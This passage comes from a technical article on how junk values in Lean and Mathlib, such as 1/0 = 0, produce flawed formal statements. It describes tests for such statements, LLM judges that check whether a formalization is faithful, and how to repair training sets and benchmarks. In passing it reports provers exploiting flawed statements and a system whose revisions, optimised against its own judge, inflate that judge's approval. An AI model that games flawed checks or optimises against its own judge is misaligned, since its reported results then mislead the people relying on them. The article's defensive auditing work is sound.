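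### Leaving the junk value unspecified

A stronger test is to remove the junk value from the statement. Replace division by an arbitrary function d that agrees with division whenever the denominator is nonzero, and ask whether the statement holds for every such d. For "there exists a real x with 1/x = 0", this gives

`∀ d : ℝ → ℝ → ℝ, (∀ a b, b ≠ 0 → d a b = a / b) → ∃ x, d 1 x = 0`

The old proof took x = 0, but `d 1 0` can now be any number. If `d 1 0` is 1, no x works, so the new statement is false. The original is true in Lean only because of the junk value.

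If the new statement is true, so is the original, because Lean's division is one of the possible functions d. If the original is false but some d would make it true, it is false because of the junk value. For example, "For all real x, 1/x ≠ 0" is false in Lean because Lean defines 1/0 as 0, but it would be true if `d 1 0` were 1.

Here is how the test works on six statements that are all true in Lean:

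| Statement | True for every d? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| for all x, (1/x)² ≥ 0 | yes | every square is at least 0 |
| for all x, (x/x) · x = x | yes | at x = 0, the last factor makes the product 0 |
| there exists x with 1/x = 0 | no | `d 1 0` could be 1 |
| there exists x with 2/x = 3/x | no | `d 2 0` and `d 3 0` could differ |
| for all a, b and c, (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c | no | at c = 0, every value of d could be 1, giving 1 = 1 + 1 |
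| there exists x with 1/x = 1/(x + x) | yes | at x = 0, both sides are `d 1 0` |

In Voss's thread, Wieser used the second statement as a harmless case and the fourth as a worrying one. The fifth fails the test but is a good library theorem, so failing shows only that a statement depends on a junk value, and someone still has to decide whether it should.

The sixth statement passes although it is false on paper, where 1/x never equals 1/(2x). At x = 0, both quotients become 1/0, and any function gives equal results for equal inputs. Using a separate function for each division would expose the problem, because `d₁ 1 0` and `d₂ 1 0` could differ. But it would also reject "for all x, 1/x = 1/x", even though that statement is unobjectionable.

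Mario Carneiro suggested a stricter rule in the same thread: a statement should still type-check if its division were a partial operation. This rule rejects the sixth statement, but it also rejects the first two, which are harmless.

The test draws on Voss's proposal to hide junk values inside the library. Lean's `opaque` keyword prevents proofs from using a definition's value. Voss defined an opaque function `junk_value`, so that 1 − 2 would reduce to `junk_value 1 2` and 3 − 5 to `junk_value 3 5`. Both equal 0, but an ordinary proof could not show that they are equal. A proof using `native_decide` might be able to, because it runs compiled code, which still has access to the hidden value.

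An opaque function is less useful than an arbitrary d for testing a statement. If the value of 1/0 is opaque, "there exists x with 1/x = 0" can be neither proved nor disproved, so a prover's failure would be hard to interpret. If the statement instead begins with "for all d", where d stands for the value of 1/0, an auditor can disprove it by supplying a particular d.

Winston Yin proposed testing all of Mathlib by periodically changing its junk values and checking that everything still compiled. Moritz Doll and Sébastien Gouëzel replied that Mathlib relies on those values to avoid hypotheses. Replacing one constant with another would also miss some flawed statements. For example, if every a/0 were 37, x = 0 would still solve 2/x = 3/x.

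Replacing the operation in a single statement avoids the first difficulty, since the proof can still use all of Mathlib. It also takes little work when the statement has proper guards, because the guard b ≠ 0 lets Lean rewrite `d a b` as `a / b`, and the original proof then applies. Nobody in Voss's thread reported building a test like this, and none of the review procedures described below includes one.

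The same method works for other operations. For series, the replacement is any function that agrees with `∑'` on every summable series. For the Riemann hypothesis, it is any function that agrees with `riemannZeta` everywhere except possibly at s = 1. Mathlib's statement passes because its guard s ≠ 1 makes the new version equivalent to the original. Without the guard, the new version would be false, because the replacement function could be 0 at s = 1.

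Subtraction in ℕ is a special case because ordinary mathematics gives 2 − 3 a value. The author learns more by comparing the statement with its integer version than by leaving the difference unspecified.

### Asking a model to review the statement

None of the tests so far compares the formal statement with the informal problem. A language model can attempt this comparison, and some developers now give their models specific instructions about junk values.

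In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, one model proposes lemmas on the way to a theorem and another judges them. The judge is prompted with a list of junk values and told to mark a lemma as incorrect if it holds in ordinary mathematics but fails in Lean because of one. The prompt has no corresponding instruction for a lemma that is false in ordinary mathematics but true in Lean. Since the prompt uses "correct" and "provable" interchangeably, "there exists x with 1/x = 0" should pass.

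A second prompt tells a model to reject trivial lemmas, but adds that a lemma is not trivial just because one tactic proves it. The instruction to reject trivial lemmas might catch a lemma that a junk value has made too easy, but only by accident.

This one-sided check makes sense for lemmas. Lean verifies that the lemmas imply the theorem, so an easy lemma does no harm if the theorem is right. The developers also use the verdicts in training, where one invalid lemma gives the whole plan a reward of −1. It is reasonable to penalise lemmas that nobody can prove. But an auditor who reused the prompt on theorems would miss the flaws that provers exploit.

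The list also has an incorrect entry for infinite sets. It says that `Nat.encard` returns a natural number and has the junk value 0, but Mathlib has no function of that name. The description fits `Set.ncard`, while `Set.encard` returns ∞ for an infinite set. A model that applied the entry to `Set.encard` would reject the true lemma that every infinite set has `encard` at least 10, and accept the false lemma that every infinite set has `encard` at most 10.

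Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their judge the signatures and descriptions of the Mathlib names that appear in the statement. In their system, one model writes a formal statement and revises it for up to five rounds. After each round, Lean checks the code and the judge, a second model, compares the statement with the source. The judge's instructions cover truncation, rounding, division by zero and non-integrable functions, and it must reject a statement if any of these changes the statement's meaning for any value the statement allows. Unlike the rule in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, this requirement covers changes in both directions.

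The results vary a lot between datasets. Xu and colleagues labelled 25 drafts from each and estimated how many errors of meaning the judge missed:

| Dataset | Faithful items rejected | Unfaithful items accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ProofNet | 0.6% | 73.3% |
| miniF2F | 5.3% | 9.8% |

These figures cover all errors of meaning, not just junk values, and the samples are small. In the ProofNet sample, 13 drafts had such an error and the judge caught 54% of them. The estimate that it misses 73.3% corrects for how the researchers chose the sample. Even with these limits, the judge's approval of an undergraduate exercise is weak evidence that the draft has the right meaning. The judge still helped, because without it the share of ProofNet problems that passed the remaining checks with a wrong result rose from 9.0% to 15.2%.

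Finding an error does not guarantee a repair. In the problem about primitive roots, the judge correctly identified that `p - a` truncates. The model's attempts to switch to arithmetic modulo p did not compile, and the fourth revision still used `p - a`. The system also prioritizes revisions that reduce Lean errors. On the two Lean datasets, Xu and colleagues traced five cases in which a revision made a faithful statement unfaithful. The system accepted three of these revisions because they reduced Lean errors, two of them despite new objections from the judges.

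Hirtz and colleagues built a similar system, Sage, at Huawei. Its judge scores a formal statement on seven criteria, including missing conditions, wrong conditions, and extra conditions, such as those that make the statement vacuous. The statement must reach the threshold on all seven. The published criteria don't mention junk values, and the paper doesn't include the judge's prompt.

On 45 drafts, more than half chosen because they compiled but had subtle errors, Sage's judge agreed with the majority of three Lean experts 71.1% of the time. On two public collections with known labels, it matched the labels 85.7% and 88.8% of the time. The published precision and recall imply that it accepted about 24% of the unfaithful statements in the first collection and 8% in the second.

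A judge becomes less informative when a system revises statements to satisfy it. When Sage had informal proofs and feedback only from Lean, its own judge accepted 74.7% of its formal statements for a set of 300 problems, and an independent judge accepted 75.0%. After Hirtz and colleagues added feedback from Sage's judge, that judge accepted 93.7%, but the independent judge accepted only 77.3%. The model used to measure improvement should therefore be different from the one used to improve the statements.

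### How three projects combine these checks

Mathlib maintainers and outside experts audited the initial *Formal Conjectures* collection before its release in May 2025. Human reviewers check every contribution, often with a language model's help, and the project runs AlphaProof to look for errors before accepting it. The project also regularly runs provers on existing statements, and maintainers inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs by hand.

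The maintainers classify misformalizations by whether the error is in the translation, in an informal statement that leaves something out, or in the source itself. A formalizer can fix a translation error without help, but the other two may require an expert on the problem. Erdős problem 978 originally asked whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values with no repeated factor of a certain kind. Several attempts to formalize it showed that the question needed more hypotheses, and the informal version now includes them.

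AlphaProof Nexus solved Erdős problems 125 and 741(i) again after the curators amended their statements. Published results should meet this standard, because a proof of the old statement should not count as a solution to the corrected one.

*FrontierMath Erdős* does more of the checking before the evaluation. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, reviewed the statements that its automated pipeline produced. This is practical for a small benchmark, but in a training set with hundreds of thousands of statements, people can review only a sample and the cases that automated tests flag.

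### Repairing a training set

When a prover exposes a flaw, the developer should save the original statement, the proof and the versions of Lean and Mathlib. The developer can then test the repair by checking that the old proof no longer works. The repaired statement must also pass the earlier tests, because a new guard can make it vacuous. If the informal problem is missing or ambiguous, removing the statement is safer than guessing what the problem meant.

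When developers replace a flawed statement, they also need to remove its old proofs from their training data, because they often fine-tune new models on proofs that earlier models found. The repaired statement may be much harder or easier than the original, so they need to measure its pass rate again before deciding whether to keep it.

Benchmark scores need a similar correction. A proof of a statement that was too easy should no longer count, and failing to prove a false statement is not evidence of the prover's ability either way. Since the prover might solve the repaired version, the developer has to run the prover on it instead of just adjusting the total. *Formal Conjectures* provides fixed, named subsets of its changing collection for comparing systems, and a score should always identify the benchmark version used.

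Finding one flawed statement often helps the developer find others, especially if the same autoformalizer wrote them. If `⟨0, by simp⟩` proved one "there exists" statement, trying it on all the rest takes almost no effort. The developer can also search accepted proofs for the same witness or lemma, and search the statements for the same expression, such as a fractional exponent without a type. The search should include statements that the pass-rate filter discarded, because some that no prover could solve will be good problems that a junk value made false.

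Finally, whoever finds the flaw should report it to the people who maintain the statement. *Seed-Prover 1.5* removed some Erdős problems with known formalization errors before testing, and named three of them. It later found that its system had solved trivial or simplified versions of others, and left these out of its results without listing them. This avoided overstating the results, but other developers who use the same statements would have to find those flaws again.
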